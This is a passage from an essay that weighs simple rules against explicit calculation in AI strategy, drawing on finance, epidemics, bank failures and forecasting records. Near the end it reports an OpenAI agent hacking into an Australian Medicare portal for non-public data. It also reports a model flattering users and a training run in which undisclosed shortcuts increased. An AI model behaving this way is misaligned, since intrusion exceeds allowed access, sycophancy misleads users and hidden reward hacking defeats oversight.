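The calculation also assumes that returns follow the same pattern throughout those centuries, so equal division succeeds in it because data are scarce rather than because the market changes. This is the bias-variance trade-off again, and it would arise even in a perfectly stable world.

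### The reply from the optimisers

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington objected that the comparison had used foolish inputs for Markowitz's method. An investor who extrapolates from the last few years will sometimes expect cash to do better than stocks, just because it recently did. Collins repeats their example from February 2009 in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. Over the previous 60 months, the main US stock index had returned −5.66 percent and a major bond index about 3 percent. An investor who expected those returns to continue would have no reason to hold stocks.

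*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) reports a test of more than 50,000 optimised portfolios built from 13 datasets. The researchers replaced the short rolling samples with one of three alternatives: minimising variance while ignoring expected returns, estimating each asset's return once from a long period before the test, or using a sample that grew over time. The optimised portfolios usually beat dividing the money equally among the assets.

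This is a good reply to the claim that the investing case discredits calculation in general. But it is also a partial concession, because minimising variance while ignoring expected returns leaves out information, as a heuristic does. Both sides agree that an investor should not optimise on noisy recent returns, but they disagree about how much information to leave out.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with data up to 2023, including the financial crisis and the pandemic. Again, no model beat equal division on every dataset and measure. But in 72 comparisons of Sharpe ratios, the models did better than equal division by a statistically significant margin 19 times, up from five in the original study. They did so even more often when the researchers let the sample grow, as Kritzman and his colleagues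 had recommended. Gelmini and Uberti think the higher volatility of recent markets probably explains the models' improvement. If so, volatility helped the complex methods, contrary to the usual claim that it favours simple ones.

Some strategies that seem to beat equal division were probably lucky. If researchers test 2,000 worthless strategies and count as a success any result that chance would produce only 5 percent of the time, about 100 will seem to work. Hsu, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Asset allocation strategies, data snooping, and the 1 / N rule*, corrected for this in a test of nearly 2,000 strategies and found that none or very few beat equal division. Equal division itself is less open to this suspicion, because it is many centuries old and has no numbers to adjust, so nobody could have fitted it to these returns.

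Equal division still requires someone to choose the assets. Collins asks what *N* should be for an investor with two bonds and three stocks. Dividing equally between the two types puts 50 percent into stocks, while dividing equally among the five assets puts in 60 percent. In most studies, knowledgeable researchers have chosen the list before the rule is applied. Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, found that Markowitz's method did better for dividing money among broad asset classes, while equal division did better for choosing stocks within a class. This fits DeMiguel and colleagues' conclusion that optimisation is most likely to succeed when there are few assets, plenty of data and a lot to gain from a better mix.

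Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, argue that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising. Investors therefore need to know whether they have that ability, which is hard to establish without a record of their forecasts.

Equal division is a respectable rule that more elaborate methods struggle to beat reliably. DeMiguel and his colleagues claimed no more than this, and said they were using the rule as a benchmark rather than recommending it. We know how well it performs only because markets produce a clear result every month.

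### The latest influenza report

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It missed the start of the swine flu outbreak in 2009, and Google revised it several times before closing it in 2015. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer, 2022) compared it with a rule that uses a single number, the share in the most recent official report, as its prediction for this week. Over more than 400 weeks, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's system by 0.38.

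This is the "use only the latest count" rule from the model of drift and delay, applied to a real epidemic. The researchers tested it after Google had closed its system, so they could have picked a rule they knew would win. But a psychological theory supported their choice, and the rule has no weights or cut-offs to adjust. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, cite other work by Katsikopoulos and his colleagues in which heuristics did well against machine learning, including on very large datasets.

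The flu rule depends on frequent reports. Suppose flu accounts for 2 percent of visits and the share grows by a fifth each week. A forecaster with a week-old report will predict 2 percent when the actual share is 2.4 percent. If the report is four weeks old, the actual share will be 4.1 percent, more than double the prediction. With one report a year, the forecaster would be using last winter's share to predict this winter's.

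A government could use a similar rule to predict next week's AI-assisted cyberattacks if companies reported them promptly, but nobody publishes weekly data on how reckless rival laboratories have become.

### Predicting which banks would fail

Banking crises are much closer to the decisions that worry people in AI strategy, because they are rare, very costly, and caused partly by participants' beliefs about one another. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of one, because there are few precedents and economists don't fully understand the causes.

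Regulators want banks to have enough capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The *leverage ratio* compares a bank's capital with its total assets. A *risk-weighted ratio* makes the same comparison but gives less weight to assets that regulators consider safe. For example, a bank with 4 billion dollars of capital and 100 billion dollars of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 percent. If half of those assets count as riskless and the rest count fully, its risk-weighted ratio is 8 percent. The leverage ratio is a kind of equal-weighting rule because it counts a dollar of government bonds the same as a dollar of speculative loans.

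The Bank of England published an earlier version of the study, also called *Taking uncertainty seriously*, in 2014. It covers 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. "Failed" includes banks that survived only with heavy government support. The researchers took eleven indicators from the end of 2006 and looked for the cut-off on each that best separated the failures from the survivors. They scored each cut-off by

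½ × (share of survivors wrongly flagged − share of failures correctly flagged)

A perfect indicator would score −0.5, and flagging banks at random would score about 0. The leverage ratio, with a cut-off of 4.15 percent, scored −0.20, flagging 74 percent of the banks that failed and 35 percent of those that survived. The risk-weighted ratio scored only −0.11, although it uses more information. A complicated measure of whether a bank had stable funding scored −0.07.

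The researchers chose these cut-offs after they knew which banks had failed, which makes any indicator look better than it is. We can estimate by how much. The best score is half the largest gap between the share of failures and the share of survivors on the warning side of a cut-off. If the indicator has nothing to do with failure, the chance of finding a gap of at least *D* somewhere is about

exp(−2*kD*²), where *k* = 42 × 74 / 116 ≈ 27

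if every bank reported its figures and the researchers decided beforehand whether high or low values were the warning sign. By this formula, a useless indicator would still score about −0.06 on average, and would do as well as the risk-weighted ratio about one time in 13. It would match the leverage ratio only about once in 3,000 tries. Even after allowing for the eleven indicators tested, luck in choosing the cut-off is a poor explanation of the leverage ratio's success.

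But the formula also assumes that each bank failed independently, when all 42 failed in the same crisis, many for related reasons. A rule that identifies banks vulnerable to a collapse in the mortgage market may not identify those vulnerable to the next shock. The Bank of England's researchers acknowledge that future crises may be different.

They also found that the leverage ratio did less well for US banks, which, unlike most others, already had to meet a leverage requirement. Once an indicator becomes a target, banks have a reason to improve the number without becoming safer. One fear was that banks would respond to a leverage requirement by buying riskier assets, since the ratio doesn't penalise them for it. Smith (2020) reports in *The leverage ratio* that this seems not to have happened. Still, an AI company whose model must pass a published safety test has the same reason to improve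 its result without making the model safer.

According to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), some countries used leverage ratios to set capital standards before the first international agreement on bank capital in 1988. A regulator in 2006 could therefore have chosen a leverage ratio based on long experience, but could not have known that 4.15 percent would turn out to be the best cut-off.

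### A short series of questions

Since banks fail for several reasons, the researchers also built a *fast-and-frugal tree*, which asks a few questions in order and can stop after any of them:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1 percent? If so, raise a red flag.
2. Is the market value of the bank's shares below 16.8 percent of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. Does the bank have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which comes from other institutions and markets and can disappear quickly? If so, give a green flag.
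4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, raise a red flag, and otherwise give a green one.

The tree flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7 percent. UBS looked healthy on two of the other measures, so a regression might have given a weaker warning by balancing those against the leverage ratio. The tree did not flag the American bank Wachovia, which failed partly because of its large exposure to subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

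Overall, the tree caught 82 percent of the failures but also flagged half of the survivors. The leverage ratio alone did slightly better on the equal-weighted score. The tree is the better choice if missing some share of the failures is at least about twice as bad as wrongly flagging the same share of the survivors. Regulators can't determine this from the data, so they have to make a rough value judgment even when using a simple rule. Those who think a bank collapse is far worse than an unnecessary inspection will prefer the tree.

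To test the method more fairly, *Taking uncertainty seriously* also had an algorithm build trees from a random 70 percent of the banks, used them to predict outcomes for the other 30 percent, and repeated this 1,000 times. The trees performed about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Regression did better with all four indicators, and the trees tended to do better with three. The tree that the researchers had ordered by judgment did slightly better than the algorithm's trees, but the researchers had already lived through the crisis. Holding back 30 percent of the banks guards well against fitting the peculiarities of individual banks, but not against fitting those of 2008, because they affected the banks on both sides of the split.

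The study supports limiting calculation more strongly than replacing it. One simulation of capital requirements for bank loans added a simple floor to a complex model, so required capital could never fall below a set level. With the floor, losses on all but the riskiest loans stayed within the required capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the simpler standard rules. For the riskiest loans, the floor reduced the number and size of the shortfalls by about a third. A laboratory could similarly calculate the benefits of a release but require a fixed minimum of testing whatever the result.

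### Games and fast-moving markets

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's tournament is better evidence about rivals than equal division or the flu rule, which do not have to outwit anyone. In the tournament, simple rules did well against the Nash equilibrium. Each player chose once, with no chance to learn about the opponent, in games that offered 2 to 20 actions.

A player using the Level 1 rule treats the opponent as choosing at random, so the player does not need to know the opponent's payoffs. Under Dominance 1, a slightly more demanding rule, the player ignores any action that would always be worse for the opponent than some alternative. The firm held its price under Level 1 because raising it would earn either 6 or 0. Suppose it would earn 0 only if the rival cut its prices, and cutting them would always cost the rival money. A firm using Dominance 1 would ignore that possibility and raise its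 price. It would earn 2 more than under Level 1 if it is right about its rival, and 3 less if it is wrong.

Hertwig and colleagues describe three ways of scoring the rules. One averages a rule's results over all the opposing strategies, another takes its result against the strategy it does worst against, and the third ranks it across every possible mixture of opponents. An AI laboratory that negotiates with many partners might care about the average, but one defending a dangerous model against theft should care more about the worst case.

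Level 1 has no number that the researchers could have tuned to fit the results, and the tournament gave them a huge number of outcomes. They generated the games themselves, so they could look up every payoff, including those hidden from the players, which nobody can do in a contest between real laboratories.

*Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) uses a simulation of firms pursuing a stream of opportunities to study how many rules a firm should have. Rules make a firm more efficient, but too many of them leave it unable to take opportunities that don't fit. The best amount of structure fell as the market became less predictable, which supports using a few simple rules. It was also generally safer to have too much structure than too little.

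The other main result was that firms in predictable markets did well with a wide range of structures, while only a narrow range worked in unpredictable ones. So the firms that most needed a few simple rules also had the least room for error in choosing how many. Researchers could find that narrow range in the simulation by running the same kind of market repeatedly, but a real firm would have to find it by trial and error in a market where the results of each trial are hard to interpret.

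### Who had the outcomes?

| Rule | Outcomes available to the researchers | Was the rule fixed before the results were known? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide money equally | 144 to about 380 months per dataset | Yes, but not the list of assets |
| Use the latest flu report | More than 400 weeks | No, but it had nothing to adjust |
| Flag banks with low leverage ratios | 42 failures in one crisis | The idea was, the cut-off was not |
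| Treat the opponent as random | Games in 969 kinds of environment | Yes |
| Run a firm with a few rules | Repeated simulated markets | No, the simulation was used to find the best number |

These cases show that simple rules can work when data are scarce, conditions change quickly or opponents are unpredictable. But in every case someone had repeated outcomes to test the rule against, even where the person using it needed none, so none of the cases shows a rule earning trust without feedback to anyone.

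The banking case is the closest to AI strategy, but rules for the worst AI risks are much harder to test. The researchers could calculate how many failures a warning sign would have predicted only because some banks had failed. Until an AI model causes a catastrophe, neither careful nor careless laboratories will have one on their record. Smaller incidents can help to tell them apart, but only if small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes.

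Another reason to trust the leverage ratio does not depend on the 2008 data. A bank whose capital is 4 percent of its assets becomes insolvent once those assets lose more than 4 percent of their value, whatever caused the loss. A rule in AI strategy might have similar support. For example, a laboratory that can withdraw a model within an hour will usually limit the harm from an unforeseen fault, whatever the fault is, provided that nobody has copied the model. Such reasoning can justify more capital or a faster way to withdraw a model, but it cannot establish how much is enough, so the Bank of England's researchers needed data on 42 failed banks to arrive at 4.15 percent.

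## Forecasting records: politics, technology and AI

Calculating the expected value of an AI release requires either data on past failures or someone who can estimate the probabilities well by judgment. A record of poor forecasts therefore counts against explicit calculation as well as against intuition. If experts cannot tell whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, using one of those numbers in a calculation will not settle whether to release the model.

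### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. He published the results, about 82,000 estimates from 284 experts, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay much the same. Most forecasts were for one to five years ahead. Tetlock compared specialists' forecasts with those of experts from other fields and with simple statistical rules, such as assuming that each kind of event would happen as often as it had before.

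The specialists struggled to do better than the outsiders, or to beat simple rules on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Forecasts were less accurate for more distant events. Experts who explained everything by one big theory did worse than those who combined many ideas. This doesn't count against simple rules, because the statistical rules were simpler than any expert's theory and were competitive with both groups.

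Many people took the book to show that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They add that the book had no data on whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead.

### Tournaments with scored feedback

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. The organisers kept score with the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

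(*f* − *x*)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The organisers called the most accurate participants *superforecasters*. According to figures in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), their combined forecasts had about a quarter less error than those of other participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck can't explain the difference. Their record shows that forecasting skill exists and lasts. But because the organisers picked them for their results from among volunteers, it doesn't show how much of that skill came from scored practice.

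Some of the accuracy came from the way the organisers combined forecasts. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock, they gave extra weight to the best forecasters and then pushed the average away from 50 percent. This can help when forecasters know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds and three people each learn a different clue that doubles the odds. Each will say 67 percent, but someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If all three people had learned the same clue, the forecast should stay at 67 percent. The adjustment also makes the forecast less accurate whenever the group leans towards the wrong outcome, as it often has on AI.

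### Up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. This table compares the specialists on each topic with the other forecasters, using scores averaged over all the time horizons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
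|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the other forecasters and a rule that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. On borders, both groups beat that rule, but the specialists had no advantage, and errors grew two and a half times faster than on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Long-range politics is therefore not a low-validity environment in every area.

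The nuclear result is hard to reconcile with the view that sound judgment needs prompt feedback, since nobody lives long enough to learn from many 25-year forecasts. The specialists may have relied instead on durable facts, such as how hard it is to enrich uranium and which governments were trying. If so, knowing how a process works can partly substitute for feedback. But only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and the five changes involved just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and his colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance, whereas AI changes quickly. And it would have been hard to predict in 1997 that expertise would help with forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes.

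The study also found a modest use for explicit calculation. If the chance of an event is 10 percent in every five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

Most people whose first estimate was 10 percent or more gave long-range estimates lower than this formula implies. If the risk is constant, someone who has to use judgment for the first number can still calculate the rest.

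Old technology forecasts are harder to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found many too vague to judge and others impossible to check because the necessary figures are missing. One of its clearer examples, a 1980 forecast, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. That was close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

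### The existential risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast events from the next few years up to 2100 and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report these figures in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and note that few participants changed their minds.

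Nobody could score the answers about 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4 percent, while the worst put it at 7 percent. The paper suggests that the best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better. A simpler explanation is that people with typical opinions can predict other people's answers by assuming that others agree with them.

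Some of the short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

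Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four outcomes would occur. That exaggerates their error, because the outcomes were not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, it will probably do so on several tests at once, so the four outcomes were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The combined forecast of everyone was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage here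 because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not occur.

The institute had hoped to use short-range forecasting accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust, but it found no relation between people's accuracy and their views. The test is weak because it had only 38 questions, but so far neither those who worry about extinction nor those who don't can cite a better forecasting record.

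### How forecasts of AI have fared since

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected in April and May of that year. One question used a measure from METR, a research organisation, called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. The panel expected the time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A model from Anthropic had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

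In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's in October. The table combines some of his examples with the panel's forecast of the time horizon.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd 32 percent, higher than most | 94 percent by September 2026 |
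| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First famous open problem in mathematics solved by AI | AI researchers about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most expected none | None by October 2026 |

The last row matters for strategy because forecasters who were badly wrong about what AI could do were right about its early economic effects. A planner who concluded that everything would happen sooner than the experts predicted would have been wrong about jobs.

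Most of the capability errors went in one direction, but *AI 2027* was an exception. This scenario, published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) work for the group that published it, but in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was only about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75 percent. In the model of drift and delay, a company that knew the trend could add a fixed correction to its forecast. For these AI forecasts, the right correction depends on who made the forecast and what it is about.

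Feedback does seem to help on questions that resolve quickly. Todd blames his early errors on doubting that a recent speed-up would last, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected this at the end of 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, meaning their stated probabilities matched the results more closely. Superforecasters, who had the better general record, continued to underestimate the scores. Forecasters can see from the results that they were wrong, but they may need to know the subject to work out why.

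No such correction is available yet for the most important dates. The panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system to outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* found that the forecasters it tracked moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Each change may have been a sensible response to news, but nobody will know for years which date was closest.

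AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A laboratory can therefore get good forecasts on ordinary questions cheaply. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI progress is still an exception. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

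### Forecasting the effects of a choice

Even an accurate forecast of what will happen may not help someone choose. An expected-value calculation requires estimates of what would happen if a laboratory released a model and what would happen if it waited. Alexander explains why forecasts conditional on each choice can mislead. For example, a forecaster might correctly say that the economy will probably be weak if the opposition wins the next election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win.

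AI releases raise the same problem. Suppose a laboratory delays a model only when it finds alarming abilities in it, and rivals usually develop the same abilities soon afterwards. Attacks may then be more common after delays than after releases. A good forecaster will predict this pattern, but it would not show that delays cause attacks.

A decision depends on forecasts of what would happen under each option, but a tournament can't easily score these because only one option is ever taken. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this with a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which lets them test whether an AI system predicts effects or only correlations. In an earlier test, AI systems did considerably worse on questions about what would happen under a stated condition than on ordinary questions.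 Success in the game would show that a system can tell effects from correlations, but not that it knows how rival laboratories behave.

### The dispute over the probability of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, because nobody can justify the numbers. Insurers can justify theirs by pointing to past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, though nobody has seen one, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems to the loss of control over a superintelligent one.

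That leaves the forecaster's judgment, backed by a good record on other questions. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a superforecaster's 17 percent chance of a ceasefire is meaningful because they have given the same probability to hundreds of other events, and about 17 percent of those happened. There is no comparable set of events for human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. They estimate it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably who is better.

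The number is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck swamps the difference. Suppose instead that both answer the same ones. For an event with true probability *q* below 0.01, the cautious forecaster's score is worse by (0.01 − *q*)² on average, and the variance of this gap is 4(0.01 − *q*)²*q*(1 − *q*). Averaged over all values of *q* from 0 to 0.01, the gap is about 0.000033 and its variance about 0.00000033. For a 95 percent chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, they need to answer roughly

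1.645² × 0.00000033 / 0.000033² ≈ 800

questions about such rare events. This is a lot of questions, but an organised effort could ask them. Overestimating rare events in general is therefore detectable. The objection still holds for AI catastrophe, because someone may judge 800 unlikely elections and earthquakes perfectly and be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. But the record gives some reason to worry that the estimates are too low. Superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk, also underestimated AI progress the most. Low estimates of a catastrophe's probability also score well until it happens. In Tetlock's 1997 survey, the nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the other respondents did, and they have the better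 scores because no such war has happened. Tetlock and his colleagues calculated that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, so the less expert group would have the better record.

### Deciding without an agreed number

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, objects that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree.

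Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In the reply's own example, someone puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, sees a 1 percent chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The person can find this error without waiting until 2100 to see the outcome, though correcting it would not make the estimate accurate.

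Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies would raise it.

Another reply is that every decision gives some weight to the possible outcomes, whether or not anyone states a probability. Suppose that a policy costs *c*, brings ordinary benefits *b*, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *r*, and that the catastrophe would be a loss of *H*. The policy is worth adopting, by this calculation, if

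*b* + *rH* > *c*

If *b* is larger than *c*, the policy is worthwhile even when *r* is zero. These are the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and they are right that people can support them without estimating the risk. But a government that rejects every other policy is acting as if *r* were always below (*c* − *b*)/*H*.

Whether a policy seems worth adopting can depend on which of the tournament's estimates is used. Suppose a policy with a net cost of 1 would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe valued at a loss of 1,000. The expected benefit is 3 using the median AI expert's estimate of 3 percent, but 0.38 using the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent, so the policy is worth adopting only on the AI expert's estimate. AI experts disagree just as sharply among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25 percent or less and a quarter gave 12 percent or more, so the benefit could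 be 0.25 or less, or 12 or more. The assumption that the policy would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess, because the participants' estimates already include whatever they expected governments to do.

This reply is limited, because rejecting the policy doesn't reveal a precise probability, let alone justify one. The rejection is consistent with any value of *r* below 1 in 1,000, and with a higher value if the government thinks the catastrophe would be less bad. Following a rule doesn't reveal a precise probability either. A laboratory that waits until its tests rule out a dangerous capability acts as if avoiding the danger were worth the delay, but it can follow the rule without choosing between 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

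Governments can often look for policies whose ordinary benefits exceed their costs, such as better defences against cyberattacks. A laboratory with a finished model has fewer ways to avoid the problem, because it must either release the model or wait. OpenAI's restricted release of Astra reduced both the drawbacks of waiting and the risk of releasing, but did not eliminate them.

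## The record of AI development: which decisions meet the conditions

Step 2 of the argument is that much of AI strategy lacks a stable environment, repeated trials and good feedback. Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, defended a strong version of this claim. The paper uses "wicked" in the sense that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave it in 1973, which differs from Hogarth's. They applied the word to social problems that have no agreed definition and no immediate test of a solution. Every attempt to solve such a problem is a "one-shot operation", so planners can't learn by trial and error. Gruetzemacher argued that developing artificial general intelligence safely is harder still, because time is short, no central authority exists, and the people trying to solve the problem are also helping to cause it.

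He excluded more manageable problems, such as making algorithms accountable, from his analysis. But people who run AI laboratories make many decisions much like ones they made last month, and some of these matter a great deal.

### Seven decisions compared

| Decision | Repetition | Speed and clarity of feedback | Stability | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw after release | Very frequent | Days, usually clear | Fairly high, since the model is known | Mostly |
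| Choosing safety tests | Every major model | Scores in hours, but slow and unclear on whether the tests catch real dangers | Low, as models outgrow tests | In part |
| Staged release | Every major model | Days to months for faults and misuse, years for effects on rivals | Moderate between similar models | In part |
| Publishing research | Very frequent | Quick on how researchers receive it, slow and unclear on who misuses it | Low | Hardly, for strategic effects |
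| Founding a laboratory | A few times a decade | Quick on money, very slow and unclear on safety | Low | No |
| Agreeing a pause | No precedent among leading laboratories | None so far | Unknown | No |
| First use of a system that could escape human control | Once, if it goes badly | Perhaps too late to use | New by definition | No |

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how quickly developers can get feedback on a flaw. The company released an update on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and by Monday OpenAI was withdrawing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the favourable results and later called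 this the wrong decision.

The testers had compared many versions of the same kind of model and had soon seen how users reacted, so their unease fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. But this is only one case, and to know how far to trust such unease, OpenAI would also have to count the times testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine.

Safety tests are harder to learn from. A laboratory sees a model's score within hours, but the score is only a cue. The outcome that matters is whether the model does something dangerous that a better test would have caught, which may happen months later or never. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, experience with that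 test does little to help tell them apart. Feedback can also mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that reduced the shortcuts a model openly discussed, while the ones it didn't mention increased.

Staged release produces feedback that testing can't. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, testers who use the model 50,000 times have a 39 percent chance of seeing it, but it would appear about ten times a day in a first stage with a million daily uses. OpenAI released an early language model, GPT-2, in four steps between February and November 2019, and looked for signs of misuse as it went. Staged release works better for faults that appear in ordinary use than for harms that arise only when everyone has the model.

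Laboratories often publish research, but they rarely learn whether a paper helped a rival who would otherwise have failed. Anthropic had to decide how much to disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because that evidence could have helped other developers speed up, and nobody will find out whether publishing it would have done so.

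OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control advanced AI. People still disagree about whether they made AI safer or set off the race they were worried about. Pauses have even less of a record. In 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading laboratory announced that it would. This is some evidence of how laboratories respond to open letters, but it doesn't show how an agreed pause would go.

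### How long incidents take to come to light

Disclosures from 2026 make it possible to measure how quickly feedback arrives when an AI system does something its developer did not intend.

On June 19 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal run, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

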